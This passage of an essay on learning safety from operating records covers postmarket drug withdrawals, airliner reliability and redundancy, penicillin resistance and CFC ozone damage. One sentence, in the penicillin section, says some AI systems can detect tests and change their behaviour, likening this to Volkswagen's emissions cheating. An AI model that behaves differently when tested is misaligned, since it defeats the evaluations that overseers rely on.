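Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the medicines had at least one such event. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years, far longer than most of the trials had lasted. But only three of the 222 medicines were withdrawn for safety reasons, so doctors mostly learned how to use a drug more carefully.

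More recently, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a higher rate, with later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) after a median of 2.2 years. But their count also includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label, which make up most of the total. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) can have had a boxed warning, safety announcement or withdrawal.

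Their study also suggests that regulators find more safety problems when they search more thoroughly. Among drugs for which the FDA required follow-up studies to include a safety analysis, 12 of 13 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of 39 others. The FDA may also have required those analyses for drugs it was already worried about, which could explain some of the difference.

Withdrawal usually takes longer than a warning. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of 18 years from a drug's launch to its first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was ten years, and the first report of the harmful reaction typically came after four years. Regulators have probably become faster, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. A drug launched in 2000 that regulators withdraw in 2030 cannot yet appear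 in the figures, so the figures for recent drugs include only short delays.

### Reports that never arrive

Doctors report only a small share of the adverse drug reactions they could. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Over six years, Canadian hospitals treated 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only about 27 (4%).

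How often reactions are reported also depends on how new the drug is, how severe the reaction is and whether the media have covered it, according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*. A rise in reports may therefore mean that a drug has become more dangerous, or only that the media have covered it. Regulators can't calculate an injury rate from the number of reports, for the same reasons that nobody could calculate a rate from Hartford's count of boiler explosions.

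Such reports can still work well for a harm like thalidomide's, where a few cases of a very unusual condition are enough to raise suspicion, but they work badly for heart attacks, which doctors seldom think to blame on a pill. They might not have caught the harm from DES either, because a doctor treating a 19-year-old for cancer had little reason to ask what her mother had taken while pregnant. Herbst's group found the link because they had a cluster of patients in one city and went looking for a cause.

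### What the system needs in order to work

Medicines suit this kind of learning unusually well because a factory-made tablet contains one compound in a known amount. More than 300 companies made DES to the same formula, so a warning based on eight cases in Boston could apply to women everywhere. Herbs are much less uniform. *Aristolochia* plants contain about 0.1% to 0.6% aristolochic acid, and the amount changes with the season. Traders also used the name Fang Ji for several plants, so a patient who had taken harmless *Stephania* might have been counted as evidence that Fang Ji was safe.

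The use has to stay the same as well. A trial tests a particular dose, for a limited time, in a certain kind of patient. Taking birthwort once for a snakebite did not show whether the two-year gout cure was safe. American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions or for longer than the trials lasted, but the trial results are then a weaker guide.

It also helps that one patient's reaction to a drug normally has no effect on another patient's risk. Researchers can therefore count patients as nearly independent trials and compare those who took the drug with those who did not. Antibiotics are an exception, because resistant bacteria can spread between patients. As in anaesthesia, each failure harms only one patient, or a mother and her child.

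Withdrawing a drug protects only people who have not yet taken it. The Belgian women's kidneys kept failing after the women stopped taking the herbs. Herbst's registry contains more than 700 cases of clear-cell cancer. About two-thirds of them are in women with known exposure to DES, the oldest of whom was 62 at diagnosis.

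## Jet airliners: evidence from many nearly identical machines

Airlines fly thousands of aircraft built to a few designs, so experience with one aircraft is evidence about others of the same design. The same is true of factory-made tablets.

No theory establishes the limits of an airliner's safe use, although engineers can calculate the lift of a wing before anyone builds it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot use aerodynamics to show that a flight computer or a hydraulic pump meets that standard.

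The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a large fleet that meets it could still have a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall chance.

### Why testing cannot reach a billion hours

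A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a single system would have to run three times that long, or 342,000 years, without failing before we could be 95% confident that it meets the requirement. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such systems rarely cost little enough to test more than ten copies.

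Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To be more confident than that, an assessor needs strong evidence from outside the test.

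Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first, leaving the ones that rarely cause errors. In some large programs that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Eventually a repair can be as likely to make such a program worse as to improve it.

### Redundancy and common causes

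Engineers seem to escape this arithmetic by using redundancy, which means adding spare parts that can take over when one fails. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives a simple example. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and a second part fails independently at the same rate, the chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. Engineers can test each part well enough to support the first figure and get the second by multiplying, although no practical test could have shown it directly.

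The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding out of the cloud. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines.

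Backup parts can even add to the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, it is about 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing has used the same kind of argument, with very different probabilities, to defend having only two engines on its 777.

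Independent failures are even harder to assume in software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle, so programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

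Testing the versions together would again take too long. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence but can never confirm it at the reliability levels aircraft need.

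### Downer's explanation

Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as these doubtful calculations predict. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer tries to explain why. He argues that the FAA's paperwork presents safety as something engineers derive from tests and models, while in practice they rely mostly on the record of earlier aircraft.

The tests leave a lot uncertain. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

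Downer's explanation begins with what he calls design stability. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airliner for almost seventy years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use, even though both saved weight and therefore fuel. Because a new airliner closely resembles older ones, their millions of flight hours are evidence about the new one. A regulator can check that the changes are harmless and then expect roughly the old failure rate.

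This explains how regulators can predict reliability, but the old failure rate also has to be low. To lower it, the industry needs what Downer calls recursive practice, which means learning from each failure. Long service exposes rare combinations of events that no test included. Investigators work out what happened, sometimes after years of searching the ocean floor, and manufacturers change the design. The lesson is often specific, such as how metal cracks around a particular arrangement of rivets, so it stays useful only while later aircraft keep that arrangement. A manufacturer that builds a radically different aircraft can no longer use much of what it has learned.

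The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an early example. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, and two more broke up in the first four months of 1954. According to Downer, the 1954 losses revealed that stress was causing cracks at the corners of the rectangular windows. De Havilland had tested the cabin by pressurising it thousands of times. But it had first put the test section under much higher pressure than in normal flight, which made the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue than in the aircraft it sold. Later airliners have windows with rounded corners.

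Metal fatigue still surprised engineers more than thirty years later. In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps meant to stop tears, and had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. It had tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage, because it expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. It had also tested an old airframe, which behaved as its engineers had calculated. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that salt water had corroded the joints on the Aloha aircraft, and tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets then suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

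Downer calls such events epistemic accidents, meaning they were caused by a reasonable but false belief. Because the aircraft are so similar, these accidents are likely to happen again unless someone finds the cause, and finding it protects the whole fleet.

The A320 family's service record up to 2014 was too short to show that a particular failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. The family had made more than 62 million flights by then, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. If that failure had never occurred on any of them, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 20 million flights, or 1 in 40 million hours with flights of about two hours. The record can support the billion-hour figure only as an average over an aircraft's many critical systems, because each hour of flight tests all of them at once.

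### Concorde's short record

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident for 24 years, until one crashed on take-off from Paris in July 2000. Only 14 entered service, and Downer puts their total at about 50,000 flights by their retirement in 2003, compared with about 232 million for the 737 over the same period. The 737 figure looks too high, since it would mean more than 23,000 flights a day from a fleet that still had fewer than 5,000 aircraft at the end. But even at half that rate, 737s would have matched Concorde's lifetime total in less than a week.

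Concorde's record of one crash in 50,000 flights is poor for an airliner. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash. That is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight, so Concorde's was about 200 times as high. A single crash is weak evidence, and Concorde's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million. Even the lowest rate in that range is five times the ordinary risk.

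Concorde could easily have retired with a perfect safety record. An aircraft that crashes on average once in 50,000 flights has a 37% chance of making 50,000 flights without a crash. Even 27 years without a death would have been weak evidence that Concorde was safe, because it made so few flights in that time.

Downer blames Concorde's departure from the standard design. Concorde needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear, and it cruised higher than other airliners. The crash supports this view only moderately, because it began when debris on the runway burst a tyre, which can happen to any aircraft. But Downer notes that Concorde's engines were housed in pairs, which regulations forbid on other airliners, and that this contributed to the accident.

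### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX looked like another small change to a design from the 1960s. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

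The FAA had certified the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, and Boeing told airlines that pilots who flew the older model needed no simulator training. Much of the older model's record still applied, for example to the doors and brakes. But earlier 737s had no MCAS, the part that failed, so their millions of flights provided no evidence about its safety.

Regulators cannot easily write a rule that would catch such a case. Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but cannot perfectly define a light modification. The number of altered parts is a poor guide, because a small piece of software can control the whole aircraft. Companies that update AI models face the same difficulty each time they decide how much of the old safety evidence to keep.

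Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. They could do this because airlines had other aircraft and regulators knew where every MAX was. The grounding came too late for the passengers on the second plane, an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed less than five months after the first.

Aircraft built to the same design can still differ, so a fleet's safety record applies to the next aircraft only if the factory builds it the same way. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Downer considers this more worrying than an obscure design fault, since ordinary checks should have caught it.

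### Why reactors are different

Regulators assess airliners and nuclear reactors with similar calculations, but Downer argues that only airliners have enough operating experience to back those calculations up. This would weaken the argument, which people sometimes make, that if engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe reactors. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been only about a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the required level of safety.

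Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and engineers adapt each plant to the floods and earthquakes expected at its site. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that the experts then cannot count accident-free years at one plant as evidence that another is safe. This seems right, because a company that pools the safety records of its products has to include the failures.

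The record is long enough to cast doubt on the most optimistic claims. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, or about one every seven or eight years with 400 reactors. That is much more often than official assessments predicted, though the estimate depends on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three.

### What engineers can know before service

Many engineers would say that Downer makes too much of the gap between tests and reality. Engineers have landed rockets on barges without solving any philosophical problem about testing. Downer accepts this argument for ordinary reliability, and quotes the historian Edward Constant's observation that "most of our stuff works most of the time". But he thinks small doubts about a test become decisive when the claim is one failure in a billion hours.

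Downer's account of design stability is also open to challenge. He acknowledges that Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as a radical innovation, but he treats it as a cautious step because military aircraft had used composites first. If he classes changes as small too readily, any innovation that turned out well can count as stability, and his theory becomes hard to test. Engineers' analysis probably did more to make composite airliners safe than he allows.

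The best case for giving weight to that analysis comes from software specialists. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* considers the chance q that a program contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, let p be its chance of failing on any flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If careful development makes assessors 99% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail dangerously, however long the fleet flies.

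Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, an assessor with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying the 99% this way would take 98 successes in a row on projects similar enough to count together, and few methods have such a record.

Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more tests. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Some requirements had also become stricter by then. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million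 for one designed two decades earlier.

Strigini (2025) shows how much a little doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 100. The overall chance of failure on the next mission is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistaken analysis. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong such assessments can be.

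Early service reliably exposes large errors. A system that fails on average once in 100 missions has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, but one that fails once in 10,000 has about a 90% chance. This is the reason for expanding service in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this approach into a method for keeping the risk acceptable while the evidence grows.

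Past operation supports confidence only for a limited period ahead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that as that period lengthens, a cautious assessor's confidence approaches the probability that the software has no faults. A long clean record can count against a system if the assessor suspects that the tests were not independent. In examples from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the cautious assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because after enough successes the assessor has to suspect that the tests kept missing the same fault.

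Evidence from before a change can also raise confidence only so far. In the winter-to-summer example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 200 clean scenarios in summer gave a confidence of about 84%. Adding 1,000 from winter raised it to about 90%, and more winter driving would have helped very little. The limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how sure the assessor is that summer is no more dangerous than winter. That kind of judgement is especially hard to make for software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar an automatic landing system is to one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, and found that nobody had a convincing way to measure the similarity.

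## Penicillin: an unchanged drug and a changing target

Doctors today inject the same basic penicillin molecule they injected in the 1940s, so there is no doubt that the drug is the same, whereas aviation regulators have to check whether the next aircraft is really the same as the last one. Penicillin's record still went out of date because the bacteria it acts on evolve.

### In mass use before anyone knew how it worked

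In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, found that a mould had contaminated a dish of staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds, and that the colonies near the mould were dissolving. His Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), described the drug entirely by its effects. It stopped bacteria growing, killed them and broke them up, but unlike older antiseptics, it did not harm white blood cells. When he added phenol to infected blood, all the staphylococci grew, compared with about 5% in untreated blood, because the phenol had destroyed the white cells that normally kill the bacteria. Crude penicillin stopped the bacteria and did no more harm to the white cells than plain broth.

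American factories made 29 pounds of crude penicillin in 1943 and 736,000 pounds of a much purer product in 1953, according to McGraw (1984), in *The Golden Staph*. Biochemists later worked out the details of how the drug works. A bacterium's wall is a mesh of long chains joined by short cross-links. Penicillin resembles the end piece of a link, as *Drugs That Changed Society* explains, so it binds to and disables the enzyme that joins the links. Without enough links, the wall gives way. Human cells have no such wall, so the drug does them little harm. *Activities and regulation of peptidoglycan synthases* dates the first demonstration of the wall-building reactions outside a living cell to 1966, and this work helped explain what penicillin does.

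Penicillin met most of the conditions for learning from experience, even without this theory. Doctors gave known doses of one compound for a short time. Some patients are dangerously allergic, but a severe reaction usually appears quickly and affects only that patient. The benefit is also easy to see. In strep throat, it is so rapid and obvious that doctors use it as a benchmark for other treatments, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Still learning about group A strep and penicillin*.

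This success made some scientists very confident. In 1953, the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet expected the "virtual elimination of infectious disease as a significant factor in social life" (quoted in Condrau and Kirk, 2011, *Negotiating hospital infections*).

### How a rare strain becomes the common one

In 1945 the geneticist Milislav Demerec tested whether penicillin causes resistance in staphylococci or only selects cells that are already resistant. He concluded that resistant mutants arise at random, whether or not the drug is present. Penicillin then kills the susceptible cells, and the resistant ones multiply in their place.

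Suppose a hospital's staphylococci include one resistant cell for every million sensitive ones. Each round of treatment kills 99% of the sensitive cells and none of the resistant ones, and the survivors multiply until there are as many bacteria as before. If r is the starting ratio of resistant to sensitive cells, and s is the share of sensitive cells that survive a round, the ratio after k rounds is

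r × (1/s)^k

Here s is 0.01, so the ratio grows a hundredfold each time. The table assumes that the hospital treats 1,000 new patients in each round, each patient catches one strain at random from the hospital's bacteria, and treatment fails only if the strain is resistant.

| Round | Resistant to sensitive cells at the start | Expected failures among 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
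| 2 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 990 |

After two rounds, the hospital has about a 90% chance of having cured all 2,000 patients. If so, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 667. But the rate is 1 in 100 in the third round and 1 in 2 in the fourth. The calculation was reasonable for the bacteria those 2,000 patients had, but treating them changed the bacteria that later patients would catch. Pooling more data doesn't solve the problem, because after three rounds the hospital has recorded only about ten failures in 3,000 treatments, and in the next round half of all treatments fail.

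Resistance spreads more slowly than this in real hospitals, because new patients bring in sensitive strains, many bacteria are never exposed to the drug, and resistance can slow growth. Suppose a resistant strain divides nine times in the time a sensitive one divides ten. Over 100 generations of the sensitive strain without penicillin, the ratio of resistant to sensitive bacteria falls by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand, which more than cancels the hundredfold gain from one round of treatment. The spread of resistance therefore depends on how often people use the drug as well as how many bacteria it kills.

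*Antibiotic-resistant staphylococci acquired during the first year of life* shows a similar shift in babies. Researchers found *Staphylococcus aureus* in 352 babies, 72% of those studied, and 22% of these carriers had a strain resistant to at least one antibiotic. By the age of one, only 12% of the babies still carried the bacterium in their noses, but 64% of the remaining strains resisted penicillin. Resistant strains had become less common too, but sensitive ones had declined much more. Giving the baby penicillin seemed to matter more than giving the baby other antibiotics or treating others in the household.

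### Early warnings and Mary Barber's counts

The first warning came before doctors had published any results from patients. Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, dates their paper to 28 December 1940. The first report of treatment in humans, covering ten cases, followed in 1941, according to the bibliography entry *ABRAHAM, Sir Edward Penley*. In 1942 the American physician Charles Rammelkamp reported that staphylococci exposed to penicillin had become more resistant, in one case sixteenfold in two days.

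At the end of his Nobel lecture, Fleming warned, "If you use penicillin, use enough." He imagined a Mr X who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin and makes his streptococci resistant. Mr X then infects his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works.

That advice helps when resistance builds up in small steps, because a full dose also kills bacteria that are only slightly resistant. But it does little against a strain that already makes enough of the enzyme to survive. In the example above, a dose that killed 99.9% of the sensitive cells would multiply the ratio of resistant to sensitive cells by 1,000 per round instead of 100.

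Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found this kind of strain spreading in 1947. King's College London reports that she found 30% resistance in a series of 100 patients. The Royal Society of Biology credits her as the first to recognise the cause, the growth of a small minority of cells that could make the enzyme. According to the MRC Laboratory of Medical Sciences, she identified strains by testing which viruses could infect them, and found that nurses were carrying the infection between wards.

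TIME's *Cooling the Hot Staph* reported that by late 1957, 88% of *Staphylococcus aureus* cultures at Hammersmith resisted penicillin. The two Hammersmith figures may not come from comparable samples, but a 1959 comparison also suggests that heavy hospital use was a cause of resistance. The Medical Officer of Health for Barking, in east London, reported resistance in 82.2% of 213 strains from hospital inpatients and 47.0% of 68 strains from outpatients.

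Doctors treating individual patients could easily miss this. Condrau and Kirk describe clinicians who judged antibiotics by how their own patients responded, while microbiologists looked at the bacteria of the whole hospital. A treatment could cure the patient and still raise the proportion of resistant bacteria on the ward. The harm from one treatment was small, but it added to the risk for other people, so the patients were not independent trials.

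Barber responded by restricting common antibiotics. TIME reported that this, together with strict discipline for doctors and nurses, had checked the spread of resistant strains. Because the hospital did both at once, we cannot tell how much each contributed. But the result suggests that a hospital can partly reverse resistance if it acts on its own counts of resistant strains.

### The present burden

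Drug companies responded to resistance with new antibiotics, and bacteria evolved resistance to those too. The best estimate of the total harm comes from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), published in The Lancet. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning those people would have survived if the usual drugs had worked on their infections. Its larger figure, 4.71 million, counts everyone who died with a resistant infection and would have survived with no infection, so it includes the 1.14 million.

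The same researchers forecast more than 39 million deaths from resistant infections between 2025 and 2050 (CIDRAP, *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*). The forecast extends past trends, and better care or new drugs could lower the toll. The World Health Organization (WHO) was still using this forecast and the 2021 death figure in November 2026 (Shetty, 2026, *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*).

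In 2023, the latest year in WHO's surveillance figures, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections resisted antibiotic treatment. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that more than 40% of *E. coli* and over 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two common causes of bloodstream infection, resisted the first-choice drugs for these infections. The data are weakest where they are most needed, and nearly half of all countries reported nothing for 2023. About half of those that did report lacked systems to produce reliable figures. Only 36% of countries have a laboratory that can test all the bacteria and fungi WHO monitors, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

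### The bacterium that stayed sensitive

Fleming's story of Mr X used the wrong bacterium to illustrate penicillin resistance. Group A streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat, has remained sensitive to penicillin for about eighty years. Rammelkamp had already noticed in 1942 that a streptococcus did not become resistant when his staphylococci did. Group A streptococcus can still evolve resistance to other drugs. Horn, Zabriskie and colleagues point out in *Why Have Group A Streptococci Remained Susceptible to Penicillin?* (1998) that it had already done so when specialists met in the 1990s to discuss the puzzle.

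The most likely explanation is that resistance would weaken group A streptococcus too much. Staphylococci can make an enzyme that destroys penicillin without changing their wall-building enzymes. Streptococci become resistant by gradually changing those wall-building enzymes, according to *A review of penicillin binding protein and group A Streptococcus*. When researchers engineered group A streptococci with enzymes that penicillin binds less well, the bacteria grew slowly and had abnormal shapes. *Antibiotic Treatment, Mechanisms for Failure, and Adjunctive Therapies for Infections* also describes bacteria that could become resistant by making less of a surface protein, but then could no longer cause disease. That paper still describes the full explanation as elusive. The pneumococcus, a related species, has however become resistant by changing the same kind of enzyme.

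In *Identification of Streptococcus pyogenes isolates with reduced beta-lactam susceptibility*, Amusin, Simons and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of change in 902 samples from American children with sore throats. Twenty-five carried enzyme variants linked to reduced sensitivity. The variant strains they tested took about 1.5 to 2 times as much penicillin as usual to stop growing, still below the level that counts as resistance. The team knows of no confirmed case of group A streptococcus resisting penicillin or a related drug in a patient.

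A close relative of group A streptococcus has become resistant to penicillin, though rarely. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Penicillin-resistant Streptococcus dysgalactiae subsp. equisimilis and the association with penicillin-binding protein mutations*, describe a 65-year-old man who had taken penicillin for three years to prevent skin infections. His bacteria had 11 changes in one wall-building enzyme, and stopping them took at least 64 times the usual concentration of penicillin. This is consistent with the long treatment having selected for the strain, but one case cannot prove it. The group A streptococcus record shows that evolution does not defeat every drug, but eighty years of susceptibility do not rule out future resistance.

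### What a changing object does to old evidence

Because stone is passive, old observations of a stone arch keep most of their value while the load and the condition of the masonry stay the same. Bacteria adapt, though without foresight. A count of past cures becomes weaker evidence as the bacteria change, and heavy use of penicillin can speed that change. The loss can be worse than for the driverless car that went from winter to summer driving, because the car's assessor at least expected summer to be no more dangerous, while penicillin selects for the bacteria it cannot kill.

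New test results for bacteria are still trustworthy, however, because a staphylococcus cannot recognise a test and pretend to be sensitive. Monitoring can therefore work if laboratories keep taking new samples, especially where doctors use the most antibiotics. A laboratory needs about 300 samples with no resistant strain to rule out a resistant share above 1%. Even that result would soon be out of date in the worked example, where a share of 1% becomes 50% after one more round.

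Laboratories also have to measure how close the bacteria are to resistance. Xie and colleagues warn that many automated tests are not designed to detect small changes below the official threshold. They suggest sequencing bacterial genomes to find new variants, then measuring how much penicillin each one survives. Counting failed treatments is a poor substitute, because in some studies penicillin fails in up to 40% of group A streptococcus throat infections even though the bacteria are sensitive to it. One possible reason, according to *A Review of the Impact of Streptococcal Infections and Antimicrobial Resistance*, is that other bacteria in the throat destroy the drug. Monitoring only protects patients if someone can restrict the drug or change the treatment in response, as Barber did.

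Fresh samples can mislead when the system being tested can detect the test and change its behaviour, as some AI systems can. In a simpler case, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the test would have produced further clean results without showing what the cars emitted in traffic. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

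## Refrigerant gases: reversibility, recall and the Collingridge dilemma

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the gases that cooled most household refrigerators for much of the twentieth century. Their stability made them safe to keep in a kitchen, but it also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it.

### A safer refrigerant

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are toxic, two can burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a gas now known as CFC-12 was neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

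The safety record that followed was excellent. CFC-12 is a single compound, so one maker's product was the same as another's. A refrigerator that lost its gas stopped cooling and the owner called a repairer, but the leak seldom hurt anyone. Manufacturers also began using CFCs in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. Spray cans released all their gas in normal use, whereas refrigerators released it by accident, but nobody had a reason to think the difference mattered. By 1974 factories were making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs.

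If 100 million refrigerators had run without poisoning anyone, the rule of three would correctly put the rate of poisoning below 3 in 100 million, but that figure would not measure damage to the ozone layer. A refrigerator's cooling circuit held about 150 g of gas, or one five-billionth of a year's output in 1974, and no instrument could have detected its effect on the stratosphere. The harm appeared only in aggregate, so a count of individual failures could not include it. Penicillin's harm also built up across many uses, but a laboratory could find a resistant infection in a single patient.

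### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Rain washes many gases out of the air, and chemical reactions in the lower atmosphere break up many others. Neither process removes much CFC. Winds mix the gas through the whole atmosphere, and over several years some of it rises into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

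Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it into a less harmful compound. This is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can do so much damage.

All the ozone above a typical place would form a layer only about 3 mm thick if brought to ground-level pressure and 0 °C. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office for the ozone treaties, explains that this ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

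### Theory gave the first warning

In 1971 and 1972 the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFC-11, the other main CFC, from a ship sailing between Britain and Antarctica. He found it everywhere, in amounts suggesting that most of what industry had released was still in the air. His 1973 report stated that the presence of such compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where the gas would end up. He and Mario Molina looked for a process that would remove it from the lower atmosphere and found none that acted quickly enough. The gas would therefore reach the stratosphere, where known chemistry implied that its chlorine would destroy ozone. They published the argument in *Nature* in 1974, before anyone had observed ozone loss caused by CFCs.

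No track record could have given this warning in time. Skin cancer takes decades to develop and was already common, so doctors would have had even more trouble tracing extra cases to refrigerants than tracing infertility to DES.

But the theory did not predict where the worst damage would appear. The two reactions above need free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere, so scientists expected a gradual thinning. They were also unsure how large it would be. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 16%, and in 1984 it estimated 2% to 4%.

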